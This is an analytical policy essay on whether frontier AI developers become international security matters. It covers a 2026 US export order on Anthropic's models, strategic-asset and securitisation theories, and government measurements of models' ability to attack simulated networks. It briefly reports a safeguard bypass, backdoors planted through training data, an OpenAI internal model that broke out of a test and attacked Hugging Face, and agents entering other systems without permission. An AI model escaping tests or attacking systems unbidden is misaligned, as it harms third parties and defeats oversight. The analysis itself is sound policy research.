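# Whether a company developing general-purpose AI can avoid becoming an international security matter

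## The question, the argument and the terms

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company switched both models off for all its customers to be sure of complying. The department lifted the order eighteen days later, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed in the meantime.

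Software companies routinely deal with governments over privacy, competition, tax and consumer protection. Governments also use export controls, largely for reasons of defence and foreign policy. An export control is a legal rule that requires a licence before an item, a piece of software or knowledge reaches foreign persons or countries. When a government applies one to a commercial AI model, it treats the company behind the model as a security matter as well as a business. The question is whether a company that builds general-purpose AI can avoid this treatment by behaving differently or choosing other customers, or whether building such AI is enough to bring it about.

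### The companies and their models

General-purpose AI means an AI model that can perform many kinds of task, rather than one built for a single task. The same model can draft a contract, translate a letter and find the fault in a program. The term is standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to define its scope, and its chapter on malicious use covers criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks.

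A frontier developer is a company whose best model is among the most capable at the time. A company can therefore lose this status if its models stay the same while others improve. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI when it considers which American companies a government might take over.

Something is dual-use if it serves both civilian and military or hostile purposes. The Commerce Department runs US "dual-use" export controls mainly under a 2018 statute. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, explains that this statute lets the department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence.

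How a company distributes its model also matters. A model's weights are the numerical parameters it acquires in training, and together with its architecture they make up the complete working model. A hosted model runs on the company's or its partners' computers. The user sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back but never sees the weights, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes. An open-weight model is one whose weights the company publishes, so anyone with enough computing power can run it.

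Anthropic could turn Fable off in an evening because it hosted the model. Nobody can turn off an open-weight model once copies are in circulation. A government can give orders to the company that hosts a model, but it also depends on that company for its own use of the model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), a single-author preprint, argues that open weights suit a state best because no vendor can take them away.

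### Security matters and the levels of state involvement

A security matter is something a state handles through its defence, intelligence, export-control or emergency powers, and not only through ordinary business law. While alarmed speeches by ministers don't meet this definition, an unpublicised licensing letter issued under one of these powers does.

State involvement comes in degrees, and five levels are enough to tell the cases apart:

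- Level 0 is ordinary regulation. The EU's AI Office may demand documents from a developer and evaluate its models under published articles of the EU AI Act, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank, sets out.
- At level 1 the state tests models and receives briefings. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute both spent time attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before Anthropic launched it.
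- At level 2 the state sets conditions on who may use the models. In June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, after the US government had asked it to.
- At level 3 the state compels or excludes the company. Early in 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars or discourages agencies and contractors from using a supplier's products.
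- At level 4 the state owns or directs the company. Among American frontier developers there is so far only a proposal: Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a five per cent public stake in each leading AI company. A holding of that size would not give the government control.

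Level 1 is the hard one to classify because voluntary testing involves no legal power, so it makes sense to look at who does the testing and why. If a market regulator tests a model to enforce product law, that is level 0. If a government tests it to learn what an enemy could do with it, the model has become a security matter, even if the arrangement is friendly. Official testers have moved towards national security work. RUSI points out that Britain renamed its institute from "safety" to "security" and that the US testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now has a mandate focused on national security.

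The June order is also hard to classify. Formally, it was a condition on users. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, Anthropic needed a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere. But the order took a product off the market worldwide, which looks much more like compulsion. If a measure's level depends on its terms and not its side effects, the order belongs at level 2, but a reader could put it at level 3 without getting the facts wrong.

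The Cairo Review describes a similar continuum for the United States. It runs from visibility (reporting, evaluations, disclosure of computing clusters) through conditional permission to what the Review calls operational integration, meaning classified development work, secure facilities and government priority on capacity. Outright nationalisation comes only if all that fails, or after a crisis. In this sequence the state pulls the company closer, but the supply-chain designation pushed a company away, so the five levels also have to cover exclusion. A company doesn't have to move through them in order. Within about half a year, Anthropic was first excluded, then opened Fable to government testers, then had conditions put on its users. It is also harder to tell where a company sits on the scale in China, where, according to the Cairo Review, the state steers companies through registration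 rules, procurement and administrative guidance, and so has less need of a dramatic order.

### What makes a security matter international

A security matter becomes international when it turns into an issue between states. It qualifies if it meets any one of three criteria.

One test is whether a state takes measures against foreigners. The June order clearly meets it, because it sorted users by nationality. This is the easiest test to meet, since practically any export control is enough, and one government can act alone without any other government noticing.

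Another government may complain. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. That complaint was about hardware rather than an AI developer. Foreign governments can also worry without complaining. European leaders met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit days after the June order, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the order.

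Governments may also hold talks. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to start what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

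Not all talks between governments about AI count here. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent also said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That agreement concerns how armed forces behave, and it could stand even if no private company built AI. But when two governments exchange information about pre-release testing, they are discussing the products of the few companies whose models raise the subject, whether or not they name the companies.

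### Four things a company might hope to avoid

People who disagree about whether a company can avoid becoming an international security matter often mean different things by "avoid."

A company might hope to avoid notice, so that no security agency takes an interest in its models. If it accepts notice, it might still hope to avoid conditions on its customers, and if it accepts those, it might still hope to avoid compulsion, meaning orders it cannot refuse or exclusion for refusing. Notice, conditions and compulsion correspond roughly to levels 1, 2 and 3, with level 4 as the extreme of compulsion. Taking a side between states is a separate matter, because a company can take a side without receiving any order, and it can work closely with its own government's testers while selling to many other countries.

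A company may therefore attract notice and still avoid compulsion, which many would call a good result. Anthropic does not seem to want to avoid notice. It invited the testers in, and although it objected to how the government had used its power in the June order, it repeated in the same statement its view that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process.

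The Cairo Review's analysis suggests how a company might take a side without quite intending to. In its reading, Anthropic argues both that advanced AI needs strong safety governance and that the United States and its leading labs should keep a decisive lead over China. As the safety case becomes more persuasive, the case for denying China the technology grows stronger, and Beijing has more reason to regard American labs as part of a national-security project.

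### The argument

The case that a frontier developer cannot stay out has three premises.

1. P1: A model that is good at general work is also good at things that states treat as security matters, and its developer cannot fully separate the two.
2. P2: States that see such abilities treat their holder as a security matter.
3. P3: No choice open to the company, short of leaving the frontier, prevents this.
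4. Conclusion: A frontier developer cannot avoid becoming a security matter.

The argument is valid, which means only that anyone who accepts all three premises must accept the conclusion. P1 is the claim that the company will have the abilities, and P2 links those abilities to how states treat the company. P3 rules out any choice by which the company could avoid that treatment. Someone might object that P2 covers only abilities that states *see*, so a company could avoid the treatment by keeping its abilities secret. But secrecy is one of the choices P3 rules out. It may not be a good choice anyway, since the Cairo Review lists a capability jump that officials learn about too late among the events most likely to bring tighter control.

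The premises show that the company will become a security matter, but not that the matter will be international. To show that, the argument also needs the premise that frontier models reach users in many countries, so a state that restricts them will end up restricting foreigners, or other states will react. This is plausible for a hosted model sold worldwide, but much less obvious when a government tests a model, is satisfied and says nothing.

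"Treat as a security matter" must also mean the same thing throughout the argument. At level 1, P2 is fairly easy to believe and the conclusion is modest, but at level 3 the conclusion is alarming and P2 needs far more support. Defending the premises with examples of testing and then drawing a conclusion about compulsion would be cheating.

### What would count against each premise

P1 would be in doubt if someone built a model that led the field in general work but was poor at, for example, breaking into computer systems, and stayed poor after skilled outsiders had tried to draw the ability out. Safeguards that block dangerous requests are a weaker kind of separation, because the model still has the ability. Anthropic said in June that no tester had found a method that broadly defeated Fable's safeguards, but that it expected somebody to find one eventually and that perfect resistance did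 not seem possible for any provider. Companies do not usually volunteer that about their own products, though the admission also supported Anthropic's argument that one narrow bypass should not lead to a recall.

The bypass shows why it is difficult to separate defensive from offensive uses. According to Anthropic, it amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix the flaws. Defenders make that request every day, and an attacker could use the same list of flaws. Anthropic added that other companies' public models could do as much. If so, P1 also holds for many models below the frontier, and anyone who defends P1 has to explain why states should single out frontier developers.

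Several writers support P2. War on the Rocks (2025), a defence-policy magazine, published the view that advanced AI labs are "more like private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs" than like pharmaceutical firms. Grogan presents AI as following every earlier dual-use technology that changed the balance of state power. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, argue that AI has already crossed the threshold from commercial software to strategic national asset. But these are arguments, while P2 is a claim about what states do. The War on the Rocks piece is largely about how states *ought* to treat the labs, and its complaint is that states still treat them as commercial ventures.

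The step from an ability being a security matter to its holder being one also needs more defence than it usually gets, since a locksmith can open other people's doors and is still treated as a tradesman. Evidence against P2 would be a state that knew what a company's models could do and left the company under ordinary business law, or an earlier technology of similar power whose makers stayed ordinary businesses. Courts could also weaken P2 by ruling that a government lacks the legal means to treat a company as a security matter. According to Harvard Law Review, it is doubtful that letting a foreigner query a hosted model is an "export" under the existing rules. The US decision to lift the June order after eighteen days is weak evidence against P2 at best, because the Commerce Secretary said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, and a business that needs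 such approval is still being treated as a security matter.

P3 is the most vulnerable of the three premises because a single good counterexample would refute it. The counterexample would be a company that stayed at the frontier, made some identifiable choice (where to incorporate, whom to serve, whether to publish its weights) and for that reason escaped the treatment other frontier developers got. Without the comparison with other developers, nobody could tell whether the choice had worked or the government had not yet acted on the company. "The frontier" must also refer only to capability. If a defender of P3 could say that any company left alone was never really at the frontier, no evidence could count against the premise, and we would learn nothing from it about what companies can do.

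## When a technology becomes a matter for the state

P2 is the step from what a model can do to how governments treat the company that made it. Whether it holds depends on why governments take anything out of ordinary business law, which scholars explain in two ways. Some argue that certain goods matter to a nation in ways that markets neglect, and that sensible leaders will act on that. Others argue that a subject becomes a security matter when officials, experts or companies present it as a threat and enough of the right people agree. A company that wanted governments to leave it alone would need different advice depending on which explanation is closer to the truth.

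### What makes an asset strategic

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, ask which goods and technologies need attention from the highest levels of the state. Their answer is a formula:

Strategic level of an asset = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Freight transport does more for growth than high-end fashion, so it scores higher.

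An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the people who make or buy the asset. A firm that researches a foundational technology cannot charge everyone who later profits from it, so it does less research than would be best for the country. Ding and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to armed services, since a navy left to itself puts its own interests first.

Nationalization here means how far the externality favours one nation over its rivals, not public ownership. Basic medical research scores low, however valuable it is, because its benefits cross borders easily. Ding and Dafoe call an externality rivalrous when it favours one nation.

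Because the factors multiply, a zero in any one makes the product zero. American infantry platoons depend on the M240 machine gun, but most countries can build or buy such a weapon, so its supply doesn't worry leaders. A new brewing technique might give its inventor a lead that nobody could close, but it still wouldn't affect the power of nations. Middling scores also produce a low result, so an asset that scores 0.5 on all three factors ends up at 0.125.

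All three factors are continuous, so there is no threshold at which an asset becomes strategic. That makes Richards and Arrington's claim that AI has crossed a threshold hard to interpret. On Ding and Dafoe's theory, AI can only have become more strategic, and anyone who claims it has should say which factor increased.

### Where the externality comes from

Most of the theory's detail concerns the externality, which Ding and Dafoe trace to three "logics".

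The cumulative logic applies where early success makes later success easier and latecomers struggle to enter. Aircraft engines are the main example. When Ding and Dafoe wrote, China's defence firms still trailed the best producers despite government support, because the research is expensive and each generation of engine builds on experience with the last. The barrier is even higher for stealth fighters. Much of the knowledge is held within the organisations that build them, and a rival can't get it by buying a licence, stealing the blueprints or even kidnapping the engineers.

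The infrastructure logic applies where an asset improves a whole economy or military system and its makers collect only part of the gain. Between 1850 and 1890, railroads let American workers move, factories grow and wholesalers carry food over long distances. Radar similarly improved air defence, provided that the armed services shared it. Germany had better radar sets than Britain early on, but the German navy told the air force nothing about its radar work. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected a British bomber raid, but nobody sent up fighters.

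The dependency logic applies to goods that have few suppliers and few substitutes and that an adversary could cut off. In the First World War, Germany needed nitrates for explosives, and almost 80 per cent of the world's supply came from Chile. The British blockade stopped Germany from importing them. Germany might have lost much earlier if its chemists had not found a way to make synthetic nitrogen.

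Some assets, such as oil and microchips, fall under all three logics. Ding and Dafoe think AI does too, but they treat the infrastructure logic as the most central, because AI can improve many industries and, like electricity, will probably take decades to spread through them. Their theory therefore supports P2 less than it first appears to, because the infrastructure logic often calls for routine government work. In the 1980s, the US military's weapons ran on about 400 programming languages and variations, and the remedy was a common standard, which required no special power over any software company. If AI is strategic mainly as infrastructure, as railroads were, a government can give it attention from the top through research money, standards and training, and its developers can remain at level 0.

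### Nuclear weapons, machine tools and rayon

Ding and Dafoe remark in a footnote that even nuclear weapons may score low on externality. This factor measures the costs and benefits that firms and individual services neglect, and with nuclear weapons the state has already taken all of those on itself. A low strategic level can therefore mean that a state has no reason to step in or that it stepped in long ago, so the formula does not directly show how involved a state is. A high score gives a government a reason to get more involved, and once it owns or directs the producer, the score comes down.

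The theory also has to account for governments that misjudged which technologies were strategic. In 1986 the US government designated the whole machine-tool industry as strategic, and it persuaded Japan and other countries to limit their exports to the United States for five years. Ding and Dafoe reject lobbying as the explanation, because the American industry consisted of many firms and was poorly placed to organise, and the main motive was concern about the defence industry. But "machine tools" included mature, standardised products that many countries made. New suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain were already reducing American dependence on Japan for some types, and the agreement held them back as well. A narrower measure would have made more sense, aimed at products such as grinders for ceramics, where Japan did dominate American imports. Officials of the period tended to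 use broad labels; for example, the Commerce Department included scales and cash registers in its figures for high-tech trade.

A government can also overlook a technology that its security depends on. In November 1988, Avtex, an American apparel company, announced that it was closing because of foreign competition. It was the only producer of a rayon fibre used in missiles and rockets. Other firms could have made a substitute, but the existing stock would have run out before one could be certified. Government and aerospace officials negotiated a deal to keep the company open. From 1989 to 1992 the Defense Department published yearly lists of critical technologies, but it chose them for their contribution to the superiority of American weapons, a standard that gave no reason to look for a textile supplier.

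A government used security reasoning about machine tools with little cause, and Avtex operated for years as an ordinary business even though it made something indispensable. Both cases weaken the connection between what an asset is and how a state treats its maker. Avtex is consistent with P2 only because P2 is limited to abilities that states see. Once officials saw that Avtex was indispensable, they rescued it and put no restrictions on its customers, so even an alarmed government may do something that a company would welcome.

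In the same years, however, the US government protected its supercomputer makers more actively than its steelmakers, although the steel market was far larger. The theory recommends this because experience with one supercomputer helped a firm build the next, while steelmaking had become standard technology. So governments sometimes follow the theory, but not reliably enough to assume they will.

### A closed model with a rare ability

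Suppose a company hosts the only model that can find serious flaws in widely used software. The scores below are illustrative. Ding and Dafoe score some assets as 0 or 1, but they don't score any AI system or use values in between.

| Situation | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Strategic level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this company's model has the ability | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
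| Developers in rival states have matched it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| The home state runs the company itself | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 |

Importance is high because banks, hospitals and armed forces all run the software. The externality is also high because the company earns subscription fees but doesn't pay for the damage if a customer breaks into a power station, or collect the full value of the repairs when defenders fix flaws. Nationalization is high as long as only one country can give its own defenders early access.

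Once developers in rival states have matched the ability, that relative advantage mostly disappears. The strategic level falls by more than three quarters, whatever the other two scores are. Yet the danger has not fallen, because more people can now break into the same systems. Raising the importance score to its maximum of 1, on the argument that wider access makes the ability more important, lifts the result only from 0.14 to 0.16.

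The formula measures how much an asset matters in competition between nations, not how dangerous it is. Ding and Dafoe note that an asset without rivalrous effects may still deserve government attention for its absolute benefits, and the same must be true of absolute harms. They class ozone, for example, as important and full of externalities but not rivalrous. A government that followed the theory would therefore have less reason to keep foreigners away from the model after rivals had caught up, but as much reason as before to worry about break-ins.

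### From the asset to the company

Ding and Dafoe advise leaders on when they *should* call an asset strategic, and compare their work to a diagnosis. They also claim that identifying strategic assets well tends to make states richer and more powerful, but accept that too many other influences are at work to test this fully. Inferring P2 from their theory requires assuming that governments mostly recognise strategic assets when they should. The history Ding and Dafoe recount gives little support for that assumption. In 1990 the US government set up a National Critical Technologies Panel to decide what counts as a critical technology, but the panel published no criteria, leaving the decision to the judgement of its 13 members. Ding and Dafoe also warn against intervening just because an asset rates highly, since governments pick badly, overspend and attract firms looking for favours.

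The theory has another gap, which matters more for a company. It is a way of rating assets, not whoever holds them. An asset makes its holder matter to the state when the state cannot get the asset without that company. This happens when there are few substitutes, as with Avtex, the only source of its fibre, or when the know-how is hard to copy. If the ability to build a stealth fighter depends on an organisation's habits and collective memory, a government that wants the ability must deal with that organisation. So the cumulative and dependency logics can explain why a particular company matters to the state, while the infrastructure logic, which Ding and Dafoe thought most central to AI, mostly doesn't.

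A frontier developer with a hosted model seems to meet both conditions, at least until others can copy it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Overall performance is a poor guide to one rare ability, so this figure is weak evidence. But if a lead usually lasts about a year, the know-how isn't a lasting barrier as jet-engine experience is, and a developer that stopped improving its models would soon lose its strategic value. A developer that stays at the frontier renews its advantage with each new model, so the treatment that P2 predicts would continue for as long as it led. This is why P3 makes an exception for leaving the frontier.

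Ding and Dafoe also sketch a fourth logic, the "poisoned chalice", which fits companies better than the other three. An adversary might tamper with an asset before the buyer receives it. They mention, for example, that altering a single item of training data can plant a backdoor in an AI system. The concern is whether the buyer can trust the supplier, and a cheap or mediocre product can raise it as easily as a brilliant one. A company could therefore become a security matter even if its models were well behind the frontier.

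### Security as a status that people confer

The international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde take the other approach in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They treat security as something people do with words. A speaker claims that something valuable, such as the state or the nation, faces a threat to its survival, and asks for measures that normal rules would not permit. If the relevant audience accepts this, the issue becomes a security issue, and officials can use secrecy, emergency powers or orders that skip the usual procedure. The three scholars call this process securitisation, and they count a claim that the audience does not accept as only an attempt at it.

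Buzan and his co-authors deliberately leave aside whether a threat is real, since real threats can go unmentioned for years and speakers can win acceptance for imaginary ones. Facts still matter somewhat in their theory, because they think an attempt to present something as a threat is more likely to succeed when the speaker has authority and can point to something people already fear, such as tanks or polluted water. By their account, a model's ability to break into computers would greatly strengthen a speaker's case, but somebody would still have to make that case and somebody would have to accept it.

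If they are right, P2 has the cause slightly wrong. It needs an extra step between the state seeing an ability and acting on it, and that step can fail.

One weakness of the theory is that the audience is often hard to identify. Voters did not have to approve the June order against Anthropic. Leicht's *Locked Down*, an essay on American AI policy, suggests that the decisive audience is a handful of senior officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took up the subject because small banks were worried about cyberattacks. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, fought the first version of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, but won only a short delay and less time for the government to review new models.

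Leicht also explains why such officials are easy to persuade. They ask whether a stranger could train the safeguards out of a published model, whether a paying customer could find a way round them, or whether a thief could copy the weights. A company can honestly answer only that this is unlikely or would take time, which does not reassure an intelligence official. Leicht expects each restriction to start as an overreach, shrink after protests, and then stay in force in its smaller form. He uses "securitisation" more loosely than Buzan and his co-authors do, to mean the state's tightening hold on AI, and he thinks much of this tightening answers real risks. He is more certain that it will continue than his evidence justifies. He mentions the "Crypto Wars", in which modern states tried and failed to keep control of encryption, but expects AI to be different because it depends on large data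 centres, nervous investors and the goodwill of governments.

### What the companies told the White House

AI companies have themselves taken part in the discussion of AI as a matter for the state. In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan and later published 10,068 of them.

OpenAI (2025) opened its comment with a line from the president's executive order that lists national security among the reasons for seeking American dominance in AI. It warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and compared the Chinese developer DeepSeek with Huawei, the telecommunications company, because the party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models. OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily share access and what they had learned with the federal government. In return, the government would give them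 classified intelligence about threats, make it easier for them to get national-security contracts, and shield them from state laws on frontier models, at a time when state legislatures were considering 781 AI bills.

OpenAI also wanted to keep the existing three-tier division of countries for export controls, with changes. Under its proposal, the lowest tier (China and a few countries aligned with it) would have no access to "democratic AI systems." Measures against foreigners are one of the marks of an international security matter, and OpenAI, a frontier developer, was asking for them fifteen months before the June order.

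The other companies used similar language. Anthropic (2025) supported the effort to maintain American "dominance and leadership", and described its proposals in a public summary as preparation for the national-security implications of powerful AI. Google asked for "balanced" export controls, partnerships with the national laboratories and federal laws that would override state ones, among other things, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). In its *FMF Response* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint body, described its work partly as managing national-security risks.

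In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) give the broadest view of the comments. They read 45 closely and used a language model to sort the whole collection by outlook. Microsoft wanted defence and intelligence agencies to adopt American models, and Amazon advertised its cloud service for top-secret work. Anthropic argued that developers should have to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national-security risks, and warned that the theft of one frontier model could undo the export-control regime. Meta also cited security, but as a reason to oppose export controls on open weights, arguing that the controls would weaken the United States and help China.

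The quotations are better evidence than the language model's sorting of the comments. Carvão and his colleagues told the model to apply the label "National Security Hawk" to any comment that stressed American leadership in international competition. The consultation was about American leadership, so the label could fit a wide range of comments.

Abiri argues that companies and politicians present AI as a race for national survival so that any regulation looks unpatriotic. heise online's *OpenAI declares AI a "national security issue" and calls for US dominance* similarly describes OpenAI's paper as using national security to justify what the company wants on competition and copyright. Such appeals predate current AI models and don't depend on a model being dangerous. Abiri cites the notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, prepared for a 2018 Senate hearing, in which he called American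 technology companies a key asset for the country and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese firms.

This evidence shows that the companies used the government's language, as people who write to a government tend to do. It doesn't show that they persuaded anyone, because officials had already made beating China a priority, as Axios noted.

In most of these 2025 comments, the danger was that China would win, and the companies' remedy was fewer rules for themselves. In the June 2026 order, the government treated a company's own product as the danger and required a licence. Anthropic came closest to inviting such an order by calling for mandatory tests, while OpenAI asked for the reverse. Even so, any company that has argued that its progress is a matter of national security will find it awkward to say that security officials should have no role in judging its products, though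 it can still object to a particular order.

### The objection that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that people exaggerate how exceptional AI is. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity and the internet, so a "normal" technology can still be transformative. They argue that even transformative technologies change the world slowly, because organisations take decades to rearrange their work around them, however fast laboratories improve their models. They also distinguish what a model can do from the power people choose to give it. To deal with misuse, they would mostly strengthen the defences of possible victims. They doubt that governments can keep capable models away from people who would misuse them, and they think that trying to do so concentrates power in a few companies.

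Other critics are blunter and say that companies sell their products by frightening people. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that would suit it. In the terms of Buzan and his co-authors, he was an influential member of the audience who rejected the company's warnings. Eight months later his own government put Anthropic's newest models under export control.

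The charge of self-interest is often fair, as the 2025 comments show, but we can't judge from it whether the danger exists. Abiri is deeply suspicious of the companies' motives, yet he accepts that AI creates serious risks in computer security and biology. Measurements are better evidence, especially those made by government testers, who have no models to sell, though they have budgets to defend and so aren't perfectly disinterested. Incidents provide some evidence too. Leicht points to one that is hard to see as advertising, in which one of OpenAI's internal models, without instruction, broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

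Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that change will be slow is convincing for hospitals, law firms and factories, which have to retrain staff and rewrite procedures before they gain much. But an attacker doesn't have to reorganise an industry. One working copy of a model and one unrepaired system may be enough, so harm can arrive long before the economic benefits do. Defenders can use the same models, but it is not yet known whether they can repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them. The "normal technology" view looks strongest where defenders have the advantage.

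Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also conflicts less with Ding and Dafoe's than the titles suggest. Ding and Dafoe also expect AI to take decades to spread, and they count electricity as a strategic asset from 1890 to 1920. A technology can be both normal and strategic. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the further step of treating AI as something the state must keep from people, which the infrastructure logic doesn't require.

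Even if they were right, P2 would not be false, because a state that exaggerates a model's danger may still issue orders to the company that made it. Their argument is of practical use to a company because it gives officials a reason to stop issuing such orders.

### Where the theories make different predictions

The two theories often lead to the same conclusion, since an important and rare ability is also easy to present as a threat, but they differ in a few situations that a frontier developer could face.

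When foreign rivals catch up, the technology becomes less strategic according to Ding and Dafoe, and a sensible government would relax controls that protected a lead it no longer has. Securitisation theory gives no reason to expect this. In that theory, a technology is a security matter because people treat it as one, and it remains one until they stop. An enemy with the same ability is, if anything, easier to warn about.

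Publishing a model's weights is a similar case because it gives every country the model's abilities at once. Under Ding and Dafoe's formula, nationalization should then fall close to zero and the model should lose most of its strategic value. Leicht expects governments to restrict open models first, partly because the leading ones are Chinese, which lets officials describe the same product as dangerous, bad for American business and stolen. If governments restrict open models most severely even though every country already has their abilities, the formula will have predicted state behavior poorly.

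The theories also differ on whether a company's own words matter. For Ding and Dafoe they don't, because a sole supplier is strategic whatever it says about itself, as Avtex was without making any speeches. For Buzan and his co-authors, a company that describes its product as a threat helps make it a security matter, but staying silent offers limited protection because banks, rivals and officials can also describe the product that way.

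The June order gives some support to each account. It lasted only eighteen days, and officials' opinions can change that quickly, while a model's importance and rarity normally don't. If Anthropic was right that other companies' public models could do the same, substitutes existed and there was little reason under the formula to single out one developer. But officials issued the order as an administrative instruction without first making a public case for it, which doesn't fit the process Buzan and his co-authors describe. The officials may also have simply learned more about the model in those eighteen days, in which case the facts about the model would explain why the order ended.

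How strongly P2 can be stated depends on which theory is used. Ding and Dafoe's theory gives governments good reasons to pay attention to a frontier developer, but attention is compatible with levels 0 and 1. The theory supports conditions or compulsion only where one company has something that rivals lack and cannot quickly copy. Under securitisation theory, a company without such an advantage can still reach level 3 because of a fear that a few officials share, and a very capable company can be left alone because nobody has yet presented it as a threat.

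## Cyber capability

Both theories start from a company whose model already has an ability that states care about. P1 is the claim that a frontier developer can't avoid having such a model, and the evidence for it is strongest when the ability is breaking into computer systems. Government testers have measured that ability for several years, and attackers have used commercial models to break into systems. In 2026 several developers also found that their own agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission.

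### Repairing software and attacking it

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program should prevent. To repair one, a programmer has to find the faulty code, work out what triggers the fault, and check that the repair stops it. By then the programmer knows most of what an attacker would need to know. The attacker still has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw, and usually has to combine several steps to reach anything valuable. That takes planning, persistence after failed attempts, and hours of work with software tools. Companies build commercial agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction) to work in the same way because customers pay for it.

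If the skills overlap this much, they should improve together, and so far they have. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from DSIT, the British ministry that runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), covers about two years of tests to 2025. Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent to around 50 per cent, and on hour-long software engineering tasks from below 5 per cent to more than 40 per cent. A general improvement at long tasks would raise both scores, so these results don't prove that the two are a single skill. But a company that sells general ability can't give up general improvement either, so the difference hardly matters for P1.

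The overlap isn't complete. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a preprint by two University of Surrey academics, cites March 2026 tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The models did much worse in phases for which they had little training data, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). A developer might therefore limit a model's offensive skill somewhat by leaving certain material out of training. Nobody has shown that this works in a leading model, and later models have done well at tasks like reverse engineering.

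### A simulated company network

AISI used to rely on "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of them. However, each puzzle tests a single skill, whereas a real attack requires dozens of steps across many machines.

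AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

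AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model, tested in May, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that one version is exactly twice as good as another. But the company had improved the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks without releasing a new product, so a government tracking only product launches would have missed the change.

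The result also depends on how much computing the tester uses. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the study behind these networks, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of computing brought a similar gain in performance, and the researchers saw no plateau. A developer can't state a model's cyber ability as one fixed number, because a customer who spends more on computing can get more out of the same model.

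Both simulated networks were easy targets in important ways. AISI gave the models access to the networks and told them to attack. There were no defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### How fast the ability grows

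AISI also estimates how long a task models can handle, measured by the time a human expert would need. If a model has an 80 per cent time horizon of 16 minutes, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in AISI's setup, it succeeds four times out of five on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models at each date:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

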